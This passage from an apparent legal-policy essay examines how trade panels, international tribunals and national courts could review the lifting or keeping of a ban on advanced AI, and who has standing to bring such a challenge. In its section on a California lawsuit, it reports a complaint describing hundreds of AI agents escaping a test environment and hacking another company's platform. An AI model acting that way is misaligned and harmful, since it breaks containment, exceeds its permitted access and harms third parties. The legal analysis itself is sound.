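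The panel treated the moratorium as a decision to delay approvals, not as a safety rule, so it did not have to decide whether the crops were safe. It rejected the other claims against the moratorium, and it recommended no remedy for it because Europe had approved a relevant product after the case began. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* stresses that a moratorium may still be lawful in some circumstances. The panel gave the example of a pause while scientists assess new evidence relevant to every product awaiting approval.

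A government could use a similar rule against an AI regulator that never decides. If the developer of Class B had applied for approval and heard nothing for four years, its government could bring a case without a written refusal. As with an American lawsuit over delay, a successful case would get the developer a decision, but not necessarily an approval.

Tribunals could use the same reasoning against a state that ended a ban without saying so. If the state never prosecuted anyone for training Class A systems and approved every application within a day, a tribunal could infer from its conduct that it had lifted the ban. American courts would be reluctant to review a failure to enforce the ban, so an international tribunal could be more useful to objectors than a domestic court.

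### Mexico's restrictions on corn

The same WTO panel ruled against national bans on particular crops because the European governments had not based them on a proper risk assessment. Mexico lost for a similar reason in 2024. In February 2023 its president had issued a decree banning genetically engineered corn in dough and tortillas and ordered agencies to replace it gradually in other food and in animal feed. The United States challenged the decree under the USMCA, its trade treaty with Mexico and Canada. Mexico said it was protecting human health, native varieties of corn, peasant communities and its food culture.

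Under the USMCA, a measure of this kind must be based on relevant international standards or on a risk assessment appropriate to the circumstances. The panel found that Mexico had no qualifying assessment. It accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine but suggested examining them through a proper assessment. The United States won all seven of its claims on December 20, 2024, 16 months after the panel was set up, according to USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*.

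A country that wanted to keep an AI ban under a similar rule would need to publish a study of the danger, and would be wise to update it as the systems changed. This needn't be onerous when the danger is well understood. But a panel that expected the kind of evidence available for food additives could make a sensible AI ban impossible to defend, because nobody can measure the risk of losing control of a system that hasn't been built.

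Drafters can also reverse the rule. If an AI treaty forbade members to *lift* a ban without a risk assessment that covered other countries, a state that lifted its ban without one would lose as simply as Mexico did. The foreign state would only have to prove that the assessment was missing or inadequate, not that Class A was dangerous. This claim is more promising than the one under general international law, and judges are better equipped to decide it.

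### Attacking an AI ban under trade law

The trade rules on food and plant health don't cover AI. If a government had allowed Class A and wanted its companies to sell it in a country that kept the ban, that government would have to use other parts of trade law.

WTO members have to open their services markets only in the sectors they have listed. Many listed computer services in the 1990s, and a panel would have to decide whether that commitment covers access to an AI model. In the closest precedent, Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against online betting. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that a complete ban on a service the United States had promised to admit was a quota of zero. It accepted the American defence that the laws were necessary to protect public morals. The United States still lost, because it hadn't shown that it applied the laws equally to American companies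 taking online bets on horse races. An AI ban that exempted national laboratories but kept out foreign products would have the same weakness.

WTO rules generally forbid bans on importing or exporting goods, such as chips or robots. The chip export ban in the US data center bill would be an obvious target for a challenge. But governments may take measures necessary to protect human life or health. When Canada challenged France's asbestos ban, France relied on this exception, and the WTO's appeal body upheld the ban in 2001. It said that a government may choose how much protection it wants and need not follow the majority of scientists if a respected minority disagrees. That would help a government defending an AI ban, although the evidence against asbestos was far stronger than the evidence against any AI system is likely to be.

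These rules help only the side that wants a ban to end. A foreign state that fears Class A can't complain to the WTO that its neighbour has removed a barrier to trade.

### The national security exception

A government defending an AI ban might also argue that its security was at stake. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's treaty on goods, allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided that the action relates to nuclear materials or military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The WTO's agreement on services has a nearly identical exception.

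Some governments read the essential security exception as leaving every judgment to the state that uses it, and for seventy years no panel had to interpret it. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* cites Sweden's 1975 quota on imported shoes, which Sweden defended by arguing that its army and people would need Swedish footwear in a war.

The first ruling came in 2019, after Russia restricted Ukrainian freight crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces much of it. Russia argued that it alone could judge its security interests and that the panel had no jurisdiction. The United States, which joined the case as a third party, agreed that the panel could not review Russia's claim. The panel disagreed with both and held that "which it considers" does not apply to the listed circumstances,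 since the list would be pointless if a state could decide for itself whether it had met one of them. The drafting history supported this reading, as the American delegate had warned in 1947 that a broader exception "would permit anything under the sun".

The panel took an emergency to mean something like armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic quarrels are not enough. In an emergency, the state has to say what essential interest it is protecting, and its measure must be at least a plausible way to protect it. Russia passed this test easily because of its conflict with Ukraine.

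Later panels used the same approach. According to the Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions*, Saudi Arabia succeeded in part in its dispute with Qatar, while the United States lost two sets of cases in December 2022, one over its tariffs on steel and aluminium and the other over its rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China". The panels did not consider the global steel glut or the tension over Hong Kong grave enough to justify the measures. *The 2022 U.S. Steel/Aluminum Tariff Ruling* (2023) reports that the Biden administration rejected the tariff decision. The United States also appealed, so the rulings have never taken effect.

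A ban on a hostile country's AI during a military crisis would probably satisfy these panels. A general ban on superintelligence might not, because the feared accident could start in a domestic laboratory while relations with every other country were good. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024), in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, object that panels pay too much attention to when a government acts and too little to what it does. Their criticism applies well to AI, since a clumsy ban adopted in a crisis could survive, while a careful one adopted outside a crisis would have to depend on the exception for human life and health.

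States that agreed on an AI ban could avoid most of this trouble. WTO members can vote to waive their rules, as they did in 2003 for a scheme that restricts trade in diamonds from war zones. GATT also allows a member to carry out its obligations under the UN Charter to keep the peace, so a binding Security Council resolution would protect a ban on goods. The USMCA lets each government judge which security measures it needs, without limiting them to listed circumstances, so its three members would find it hard to challenge an AI ban on trade grounds.

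### Do states obey?

Japan partly complied with the whaling judgment. It revoked the permits and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In 2015 it started a new research programme there with a target of 333 minke whales a year. That year it also excluded disputes about research on living marine resources from its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction, so other states could no longer bring a similar case on that basis. By the time Japan left the whaling commission in 2019, it was hunting far fewer whales in the Antarctic than JARPA II had aimed to catch. The judgment probably contributed to that, though falling demand for whale meat and the cost of the voyages must have mattered too.

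The United States did not comply with the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. When the Court decided in 1984 that it could hear the case, the Reagan administration stopped taking part and then withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. In 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming Nicaraguan rebels and mining the country's harbours, and that it owed compensation. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and Congress that year approved another $100 million for the rebels. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991.

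The overall record of compliance is better. *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004), by Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams, found that states had complied with about two-thirds of the ICJ's judgments. Bruce Wilson, then head of the WTO's legal division, reported in 2007 that governments had complied with most of the trade rulings against them. Mexico declared its restrictions on genetically modified corn without effect within seven weeks of the panel's report, with $5.6 billion of annual American corn exports at stake, although it soon amended its constitution to forbid planting such corn. But governments mostly accept a court's jurisdiction over disputes they could bear to lose, and a dispute between great powers over advanced AI would be more like Nicaragua's case than Mexico's.

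Even a state that means to respect the system can keep a ban after losing a case. The European Union lost a WTO case in 1998 over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, again because it lacked an adequate risk assessment. It kept the ban and accepted extra American and Canadian duties on its exports for years, until it settled the dispute by admitting more untreated beef. A rich country could likewise keep an AI ban by accepting trade penalties. A small complainant may get nothing. The WTO authorised Antigua to retaliate against the United States by up to $21 million a year over online gambling, but the American restrictions stayed.

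WTO retaliation is useless against a state that lifts a ban too early. The WTO sets the level of retaliation by how much trade the complainant has lost, and the foreign state in the running example has lost none. A tribunal for AI would need the power to order a halt to training, and inspectors who could check that the chips were idle.

A ruling might still be useful even if the losing state ignored it. Suppose a member of MIRI's treaty suspected another of a violation and were considering a strike on its data centres. A finding by neutral judges that the suspicion was right would give allies a better reason to join in sanctions before any strike, and a finding that it was wrong might prevent a war.

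The tribunal would have to rule quickly, and the whaling case took 46 months. But international judges can move faster if a treaty gives them a narrow question. When a coastal state detains a foreign ship and won't release it on payment of a reasonable bond, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea holds a hearing within about 15 days and rules within another 14. Whether a state assessed the risk to its neighbours before it lifted an AI ban is perhaps narrow enough to decide that quickly, but whether Class A is safe is too broad a question.

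## Who is allowed to bring a challenge

A court or tribunal, however fast, can rule only if somebody with standing brings a case. Standing is usually easier to show for the developer of Class B, which has lost orders, than for the safety charity, whose fear everyone shares. In the earlier formula for deciding whether to wait for a review, *c* was the chance that the review would catch a mistake, so *c* is zero if nobody may ask for the review.

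### The American test

The US Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies", from which the Supreme Court has derived three requirements. The plaintiff must have suffered a concrete, personal injury or be likely to suffer one soon, the defendant must have caused it, and the order the plaintiff wants must be likely to remedy it. The Congressional Research Service notes that people who sue in the public interest often fail to meet these requirements.

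A regulated company rarely has trouble bringing a challenge. The charity's position is much closer to that of the plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), who also wanted a court to restore safety rules that an agency had relaxed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved mifepristone, a drug that ends early pregnancies, in 2000. At first it required three visits to a doctor. In 2016 it cut these to one and allowed the drug up to ten weeks of pregnancy instead of seven, and in 2021 it stopped enforcing the requirement for the remaining visit. The plaintiffs were four medical associations and several doctors who opposed abortion and did not prescribe the drug.

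The doctors argued that they might have to treat women with complications, against their consciences. The Court answered that federal law already let them refuse, and that the doctors could not name anyone who had been forced to take part in such treatment since 2000. The doctors also expected to lose time and money on these patients, which the Court found speculative and, in any case, too remote. It compared them to a pediatrician, who could not challenge a new school football league just because she might have to treat more concussions. The Court also held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing", so what the associations had spent on studies and petitions did not entitle them to sue.

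All nine justices agreed. They also rejected the argument that somebody must be able to sue. If nobody has standing, objectors can still go to Congress, the president and the voters.

The charity's worry about Class A, its spending on testing and the chance that doctors might have to treat the victims would all fail as grounds for suing, for the same reasons. But the Court also listed people who often can sue when the government regulates somebody else too lightly, including competitors, suppliers, customers and owners of neighbouring property. In one case it cited, from 1998, banks successfully challenged a regulator's decision to let credit unions take on more kinds of members.

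The charity might therefore do better to find a business that stands to lose money. The insurers in the seat belt case had a financial stake in every crash, and an insurer that covers laboratories could have one in Class A. A firm that runs experiments with human staff could complain of lost customers. But under the Administrative Procedure Act, it would also have to show that the statute at least arguably covers its interest, and Congress would not have banned AI to shield laboratory firms from competition.

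An American state might also sue. Massachusetts was allowed to sue over greenhouse gases partly because it was a state and owned coastline that the sea was eroding. Louisiana is now suing to restore the in-person rule for mifepristone. Mckendry (2026), in *Louisiana presses abortion-pill challenge before Fifth Circuit*, reports that in September the judges pressed the state on whether it could blame the FDA for pills that arrive by mail. Law360 headlined its report *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit*.

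### A risk of 1 in 200,000

A risk of harm can sometimes count as an injury. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developed countries to stop producing and importing the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical uses" that its members approved. The EPA then allowed 8,942 tonnes for these uses, of which 7,659 could be newly made or imported. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental charity, objected that American companies already had large stocks and should use those first.

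In the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the charity's expert predicted that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer. The judges had at first dismissed the case because each member's annual risk was trivial, but they changed their minds after the EPA's own expert explained that lifetime risk was the better measure. The pesticide industry put a person's lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 200,000, and the EPA put it at 1 in 129,000. The judges inferred that two to four of the charity's nearly half a million members would get cancer, which was enough to let the charity bring the case.

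AI executives have named far higher risks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. But the ozone reasoning is hard to apply to a catastrophe, because it depends on skin cancer striking people more or less independently. If half a million members each have a 1 in 200,000 chance of it, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will fall ill. If an accident that kills everybody has a probability of 1 in 200,000, the expected number of victims among the members is the same, 2.5, but the chance that any member comes to harm is still only 1 in 200,000, and recruiting more members doesn't raise it.

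The charity would have to show that allowing Class A had made the accident likely enough, but Amodei's figure is about AI as a whole. In the ozone case, both sides also relied on the same model, which the EPA's expert had built. Nobody has a comparable model for losing control of an AI system.

The D.C. Circuit has since become stricter. In 2007, when the consumer group Public Citizen challenged a rule on tyre-pressure warnings, the court required both a substantial increase in the risk of harm and a substantial probability of harm after that increase. Public Citizen lost on standing the next year. Under that test, a member who lives next door to a laboratory that plans to let Class A handle toxic chemicals may find it easier to show standing than a member who fears human extinction.

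The court allowed the ozone charity to bring its challenge but ruled against it. The charity relied on decisions in which the Protocol's members had told one another to take existing stocks into account. The judges held that these were political commitments, not law that an American court could enforce. They gave the example of a fuel-saving treaty whose members later agree to lower highway speed limits to 45 miles per hour. Nobody would think that agreement had changed American law. Treating such decisions as law would also have raised the question of whether Congress may hand lawmaking to an international body.

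Suppose the council of an AI treaty approved Class A only for sealed laboratories, and the American regulator then allowed it everywhere. The charity could have standing to challenge the regulator's decision and still lose. Congress could guard against this by writing the council's conditions into the statute. It could also provide that the council's votes count as part of the treaty, as the Clean Air Act does for formal "adjustments" to the Protocol. But a court might then have to answer the constitutional question that the D.C. Circuit avoided.

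### The California lawsuit

State courts don't have to follow the federal test for standing. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. With no AI ban to defend, they are asking a judge to impose something close to one. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the order would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of filing, and would stop AI systems from researching stronger ones on their own.

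The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. Its standing rules are almost the reverse of the federal ones. Since a 2004 ballot measure, a membership group cannot rely on injuries to its members the way the ozone charity did. But the California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023) that a group could rely on its own spending, an argument that failed in the mifepristone case a year later. Under the conditions quoted by the appellate law firm GMSR, the group must have spent the money to protect a mission it already had, and the costs of the lawsuit don't count.

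The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other planned work, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That may be easier to show for the Irreplaceable Education Fund than for the Alliance for Secure AI, whose main business is AI. Someone whose computers an AI agent had already broken into would have a simpler case. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes several such incidents, including one in July in which hundreds of agents got out of OpenAI's test environment and hacked another company's platform. None of the victims it names is a plaintiff.

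If the nonprofits get past this stage, people who object to the end of a federal AI ban could try suing the developers of Class A in California instead of the regulator. Those suits might fail. California judges generally won't treat conduct as unfair if a law expressly permits it, so the developers could cite the decision to lift the ban as a defence. Federal law can also override state law.

State attorneys general can usually enforce their state's consumer laws without showing an injury of their own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked a judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued in October. OpenAI said that after Florida's filing it had paused training its most capable models until it has more safeguards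 in place. No judge had yet ruled on Florida's request.

Customers who object to a slowdown have also sued. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users accuse four developers of illegally agreeing to slow down. Buyers who think they are getting less for their money can at least claim an economic loss.

### Europe and Britain

A private party can challenge an EU act addressed to someone else only if the act concerns it directly and, in most cases, individually. The test dates from 1963, when Plaumann, a German importer of clementines, contested a refusal to lower a customs duty. He lost because anyone could import clementines. To be individually concerned, he would have needed some feature that set him apart from everyone else, as if the decision had named him.

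The charity can hardly meet this test, since the danger from Class A is the same for everybody. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected a challenge by families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji who said that the EU's climate targets were too weak to protect their homes and livelihoods. It made no difference that climate change was already affecting them, because it affects other people too. Unless the refusal was addressed to it, a developer of Class B could also fail, since other firms might build such systems. But a developer can challenge a non-legislative rule without showing individual concern if the rule applies to it directly and needs no further measures to put it into effect.

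The EU makes an exception for the environment. Under a 2006 regulation, widened in 2021, an environmental charity at least two years old can ask an EU institution to reconsider an administrative act that may break environmental law. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the charity can take the institution to court. Since 2023, a group of at least 4,000 people from five or more member states has been able to do the same. An AI safety charity would usually fall outside the exception, but the drafters of an AI ban could copy it. The procedure lets the institution correct itself first, and the signature threshold keeps out lone objectors without anyone having to prove an injury.

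British courts require only that a challenger have a "sufficient interest". In 1994 the World Development Movement, a campaign group, challenged British aid for a dam at Pergau in Malaysia. The judges let the case go ahead partly because it was important and nobody else was likely to bring it, an argument the US Supreme Court refuses to accept. The group won. In a 2012 case, Lord Hope explained the British view with the example of a wind farm that would block an osprey's route. The osprey cannot go to court, so somebody else must be able to bring a challenge on its behalf.

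The charity would therefore probably get a hearing in London, but it might not be able to afford one. The loser normally pays the winner's legal costs. In environmental cases the rules usually cap this at £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation, but a case about AI would not normally qualify for the cap.

### Mustard, rice and eggplant

India and the Philippines go further than Britain, and the results show both the attraction and the price of letting almost anyone sue.

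In India, anyone acting in good faith can ask the Supreme Court to protect the public's fundamental rights. The campaign group Gene Campaign and the activist Aruna Rodrigues petitioned it over genetically modified crops in 2004 and 2005. In October 2022 the government allowed the release of a modified mustard, which would have been the country's first modified food crop, and the petitioners challenged that too. In July 2024 the two judges hearing the case agreed they could review the decision but disagreed about the result. Justice B. V. Nagarathna would have annulled the approval, partly because the regulator had not relied on Indian studies of the environmental effects. Justice Sanjay Karol found that the regulator had acted lawfully and would have let the field trials continue under strict safeguards. The judges referred the case to a larger bench.

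Philippine courts offer the writ of *kalikasan*, the Filipino word for nature. A group can apply for it on behalf of other people if unlawful conduct threatens environmental damage serious enough to affect the residents of at least two cities or provinces. Applicants need not have been harmed themselves. The country's Supreme Court had already departed sharply from the American rule in 1993, when it let a group of children sue over logging on behalf of generations not yet born.

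Greenpeace, the farmer and scientist network MASIPAG, and others used the writ against two genetically modified crops that regulators had approved. Golden Rice contains beta-carotene to prevent vitamin A deficiency, and Bt eggplant resists insects. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked both permits and stopped commercial growing until the agencies proved that the crops were safe and complied with the law. It relied on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protecting the environment.

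The charity in the running example would welcome such a court, where it could shift the burden to the certifying body by arguing that experts disagree about Class A. But many scientists consider Golden Rice safe, and if they are right, children are going without a cheap source of vitamin A because a lawsuit led a court to reverse a regulator's decision to permit the crop. That is the loss *D* from the earlier arithmetic. An important difference from AI is that the worst plausible accident with a new kind of rice is much smaller than the one people fear from AI.

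### States and investors

Under general international law, a state normally complains about harm to itself or its citizens. But a state owes some treaty duties to all the other members, and any of them may sue if it breaks one. In 2012 the International Court of Justice let Belgium sue Senegal under the convention against torture for failing to prosecute Hissène Habré, the former ruler of Chad. In 2022 it let The Gambia sue Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya. Myanmar had argued that the right country to complain was Bangladesh, where most of the refugees had fled.

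If an AI treaty created duties that each member owed to every other member, the foreign state could contest the decision on Class A without proving that an accident would reach its territory. It would still need a court whose jurisdiction both states had accepted. Drafters could remove any doubt about who is owed these duties by stating it in the treaty.

Foreign investors can sometimes bring a claim without their government. Many investment treaties let a company take the host state to arbitration if a new law destroys the value of its investment. Quebec cancelled oil and gas permits under the St Lawrence River in 2011 without compensation. Lone Pine, an American company that had hoped to extract shale gas there, claimed more than C$100 million from Canada, but the arbitrators rejected the claim in 2022. Vattenfall, a Swedish state company, claimed about €4.7 billion after Germany decided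 in 2011 to close its nuclear power stations, and accepted a settlement of roughly €1.4 billion in 2021.

Germany had weakened its position by allowing the reactors to run longer in 2010 and then reversing this a few months later, after the accident at Fukushima. Its own constitutional court held that the companies deserved compensation for money they had invested in between. A government that ended an AI ban for Class A and restored it after a near miss could face the same kind of claim, so the decision that ends the ban should warn investors that the ban may return. A developer that arrives while a ban is in force has a much weaker case.

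Only investors can bring claims before these tribunals. The charity can at most ask to submit a written opinion, and nobody can use an investment treaty to complain that a ban ended too soon. But arbitrators usually award money and leave the law in place. The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other, so the largest American AI companies could not bring such claims directly against China, nor the largest Chinese ones against the United States.

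### Opening the door wider

The simplest way to let more people bring a challenge is a citizen-suit clause, which lets "any person" sue to enforce a statute. Many American environmental laws have one. In most countries such a clause would be enough, but in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must still show an injury. The plaintiffs in that case feared for endangered animals abroad and hoped to see them again some day, but had no definite plans to travel. Such a clause in an American AI ban would therefore help an insurer or a laboratory's neighbour more than a charity, which would find it harder to show an injury.

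Congress could partly solve this problem by creating a right to information. If the statute required the certifying body to give its test results to anyone who asked, a refusal would count as an injury, as the Court accepted for election records in 1998. The associations in the mifepristone case had not pointed to any such duty. The charity would win only the documents, but it could use them to persuade Congress to act or a plaintiff with better standing to sue. The most dangerous test results would still have to stay secret.

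The right to bring a challenge could also go to a public advocate, an official whose job is to argue against ending the ban too early. Many American states have a similar official who represents consumers when electricity companies want to raise their prices. A federal advocate would have less job security. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Emphasizes That Threshold Questions Can Reshape Regulatory Litigation* (2026) reports that in *Trump v. Slaughter* the Court held that Congress could not stop the President from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. A president who wanted the ban to end could presumably dismiss the advocate as well. Judges might also hesitate to hear a case in which one part of the executive sues another.

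None of this helps a challenger if the statute forbids review. In *Mullins v. Doe*, which National Law Review also describes, the Court considered a clause that barred review of the government's decisions to end temporary protection for immigrants from a particular country. It held that the clause also barred challenges to the procedure used to reach those decisions, except for constitutional claims. The same wording in an AI ban would prevent both the developer and the charity from suing on anything but constitutional grounds.

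A treaty can more easily allow a wide range of challengers, because its members can give standing to whomever they like. They could let any member, including those without a seat on the council, contest a council vote without showing that it was harmed. They could also let recognised scientific bodies or charities submit complaints, though few governments would agree to that in a security treaty.

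### The case against open access

Federal judges defend the narrow American rules by arguing that elected politicians, not courts, should settle disagreements that divide the whole country. The rules also leave the choice to sue to the people a decision affects most. A stranger's badly prepared case could set a precedent that hurts them.

A more practical worry is the number of lawsuits. If five challengers sue in five courts, and each court has an independent 10 percent chance of overturning a sound decision, the chance that at least one does so is 41 percent. Competitors could also sue to delay a rival's product, and a foreign government could pay for a lawsuit to slow another country's laboratories.

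Supporters of a ban also have reason to be wary of letting anyone bring a challenge. A rule that lets anyone challenge the end of the ban would probably let anyone challenge its continuation too, and the people who want it gone have more money for lawyers. Drafters could let more people challenge a decision to lift the ban than a decision to retain it, on the ground that lifting it by mistake may be impossible to undo. Developers would lose little, because they already have standing under the ordinary rules.

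Most of the other problems come from having too many courts and too much time, not from who the plaintiffs are. A statute could send every challenge to a single court, set a 60-day deadline and hear only people who had raised their objection with the certifying body before day 0. It would need an exception for evidence that emerged later, since the danger that matters most may be one nobody had noticed by then.

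## How closely judges should examine the science and the security case

A charity or developer that gets into court will usually be arguing about evidence the judges only partly understand. The judges can check only whether the agency followed the proper steps, or they can learn enough of the science to test the agency's reasoning. American judges have disagreed about which approach to take since the 1970s, when one of the main disputes was about lead in petrol.

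### Two judges on leaded petrol

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages. The Clean Air Act let it restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The agency had many suggestive studies but no decisive one, because people also take in lead from food, water and paint. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, sued. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) the full D.C. Circuit upheld the rule 5–4. Judge Skelly Wright, for the majority, held that a significant risk is enough to "endanger" people, so the EPA need not wait for proof of harm. He then examined the studies at length.

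Two of the judges who voted with him disagreed about whether a court should do that. David Bazelon thought that review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was dangerously unreliable. He wanted courts to make agencies use procedures that expose their reasoning to other scientists and the public, who would find the mistakes. Harold Leventhal replied that this amounted to giving up. He argued that Congress can hand broad powers to agencies partly because courts check how agencies use them, so judges have to acquire the technical background they need to do this. He did not want judges to settle scientific disputes. Two years earlier, he had suggested that appeal courts could employ scientific aides.

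In the running example, Bazelon would ask whether the charity's experts had seen the Class A test results and been able to question the people who ran the tests. Leventhal would ask whether tests in sealed laboratories can support a conclusion about systems that developers will sell to anyone. Bazelon's approach works best when the evidence is public and many independent experts can read it. If the certifying body keeps some results secret, the judge may be the only outsider who sees them, which favours Leventhal's approach.

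The EPA turned out to be right about lead. The average level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the decline in the use of leaded petrol. That vindicates the precaution, but it doesn't show whether Bazelon's or Leventhal's theory of review was better, because both judges had voted to uphold the rule.

### Nuclear waste

The Supreme Court soon rejected the most ambitious version of Bazelon's approach. Bazelon had written an opinion annulling part of a federal rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, largely because the agency had relied on one official's optimistic account of waste disposal and let nobody cross-examine him. In *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), the justices unanimously reversed him, holding that judges may enforce procedures required by the Constitution, Congress or the agency, but may not add their own. Drafters of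 an AI ban who want outside experts to question the testers therefore have to require that in the statute.

The Supreme Court applied the same rule in *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried waste would never leak, and the Court upheld the assumption without dissent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field at the frontiers of science. Whether people can keep control of a new class of AI systems is a question very near those frontiers, so a government lawyer defending the Class A finding would probably cite this case first.

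But O'Connor also reasoned that the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and overestimated other releases by enough to make up for some optimism about burial. Eighteen days later the Court struck down the withdrawal of the seat belt rule because that agency had not discussed an obvious alternative. The decisions are compatible, since an agency may make an uncertain prediction if it admits the uncertainty and deals with it.

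Deference on nuclear waste also had limits. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit annulled the commission's later finding that a permanent burial site for spent reactor fuel would be available when necessary, because the commission had not examined what would happen if nobody ever built one. The judges could see this gap without knowing much physics. The commission then wrote the missing study, and the court upheld it in 2016, although the country still has no permanent site.

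### Law and fact in "safe and controllable"

Two recent Supreme Court cases separate questions of law from questions of fact more sharply. For forty years, under the 1984 *Chevron* doctrine, judges had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Court abolished that doctrine in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. But in *Seven County v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court favoured deference on facts and judgement. The D.C. Circuit had annulled the approval of an 88-mile oil railway in Utah because it found that a 3,600-page environmental study covered too little about drilling and refining elsewhere. The justices reversed that ruling without dissent and told judges to defer to agencies on how far such studies should go.

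Suppose Congress lets the certifying body end the ban on a class of systems when they are "safe and controllable". American judges would then have to divide the question roughly as follows.

| Question about Class A | Kind of question | Who normally has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Does "safe" mean no risk or an acceptable risk? | Law | The judges |
| Must someone be able to shut a system down after its sale? | Law | The judges |
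| May the body consider economic benefits, or a race with China? | Law | The judges |
| How likely is a Class A system to escape control? | Scientific prediction | The body, if it explains itself |
| Is a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster low enough? | Judgement, unless the statute gives a figure | The body, within any limits the judges find in the statute |

In a 1980 case on benzene in workplaces, four justices said that "safe" does not mean free of risk. They thought a one in a billion chance of death was plainly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. The range between those figures is very wide, and the justices were considering the risk to individual workers, not the risk of everyone dying at once. A court might treat a much lower probability as significant for an accident that could kill millions, but it would have to find some support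 for that in the statute.

Judges mostly defer to the certifying body's estimate of *p*, the probability in the earlier arithmetic. If Congress doesn't say how low *p* must be, the body will largely decide that too. A statutory maximum would give judges something firmer to enforce, although the body could still meet it by choosing a low estimate of *p*.

Small changes in the statute's wording would move questions from one row of the table to another. In *Loper Bright* the Court accepted that Congress may give an agency discretion, for instance with a word like "appropriate". If the ban ends when the regulator "considers" systems safe and controllable, a court will probably ask only whether the regulator applied the right test and reached a reasonable opinion. Leaving out "considers" would make strong review of a decision to lift the ban more likely.

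Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron’s Redux*, argues that judges should be strict about law and very lenient about everything else. A court would first settle what power Congress gave the agency, then uphold any decision that is reasonable and reasonably explained. He warns that judges who start by asking whether a decision seems reasonable may accidentally defer to the agency on the law. The warning is a good one for AI cases, where a court could easily treat "controllable" as a technical term and leave its meaning to the engineers. On facts, he would annul a decision as arbitrary only if the agency acted on a "whim" or gave no reasoning at all, a standard he traces to a 1936 case on telephone companies' accounts. This leniency is harder to accept, because the agency that withdrew the seat belt rule had some reasons and still lost in court.

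### Europe's test for precaution

In December 1998 the EU's Council of ministers banned four antibiotics that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. It feared that bacteria on farms would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's own scientific committee had advised that one of the four, virginiamycin, posed no immediate risk. Pfizer, which made it, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban.

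In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the judges refused to annul an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. They held that the EU may restrict a product before anyone has proved the danger, but not on "mere conjecture". Experts must first assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow. Politicians may then decide how much risk to accept, although they may not insist on zero. They may reject the experts' conclusion if they give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. Formally, the judges looked only for manifest errors, but they examined the evidence closely, as Judge Harold Leventhal had urged American courts to do.

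The rule on rejecting expert advice would be useful in reviewing decisions about an AI ban. If the certifying body's scientific panel said that nobody had shown Class A to be controllable, and the body ended the ban anyway, it would need scientific grounds for disagreeing, and a minister's confidence in the industry would not be enough. The rule would also protect the developer of Class B if the panel had cleared its products but ministers kept the ban out of habit.

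Pfizer's case was about imposing a restriction, but in 2011 the same court, by then called the General Court, reviewed a decision to relax one. The European Commission had loosened its rules on sheep and goat flocks infected with diseases related to mad cow disease, and France objected that the science was still too uncertain. The judges upheld the change without demanding proof of safety, because the Commission had taken scientific advice and had new evidence that milder measures could contain the risk. So a European court would probably not block the Class A finding just because experts disagreed, but it would expect the certifying body to point to something learned since the ban began.

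### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

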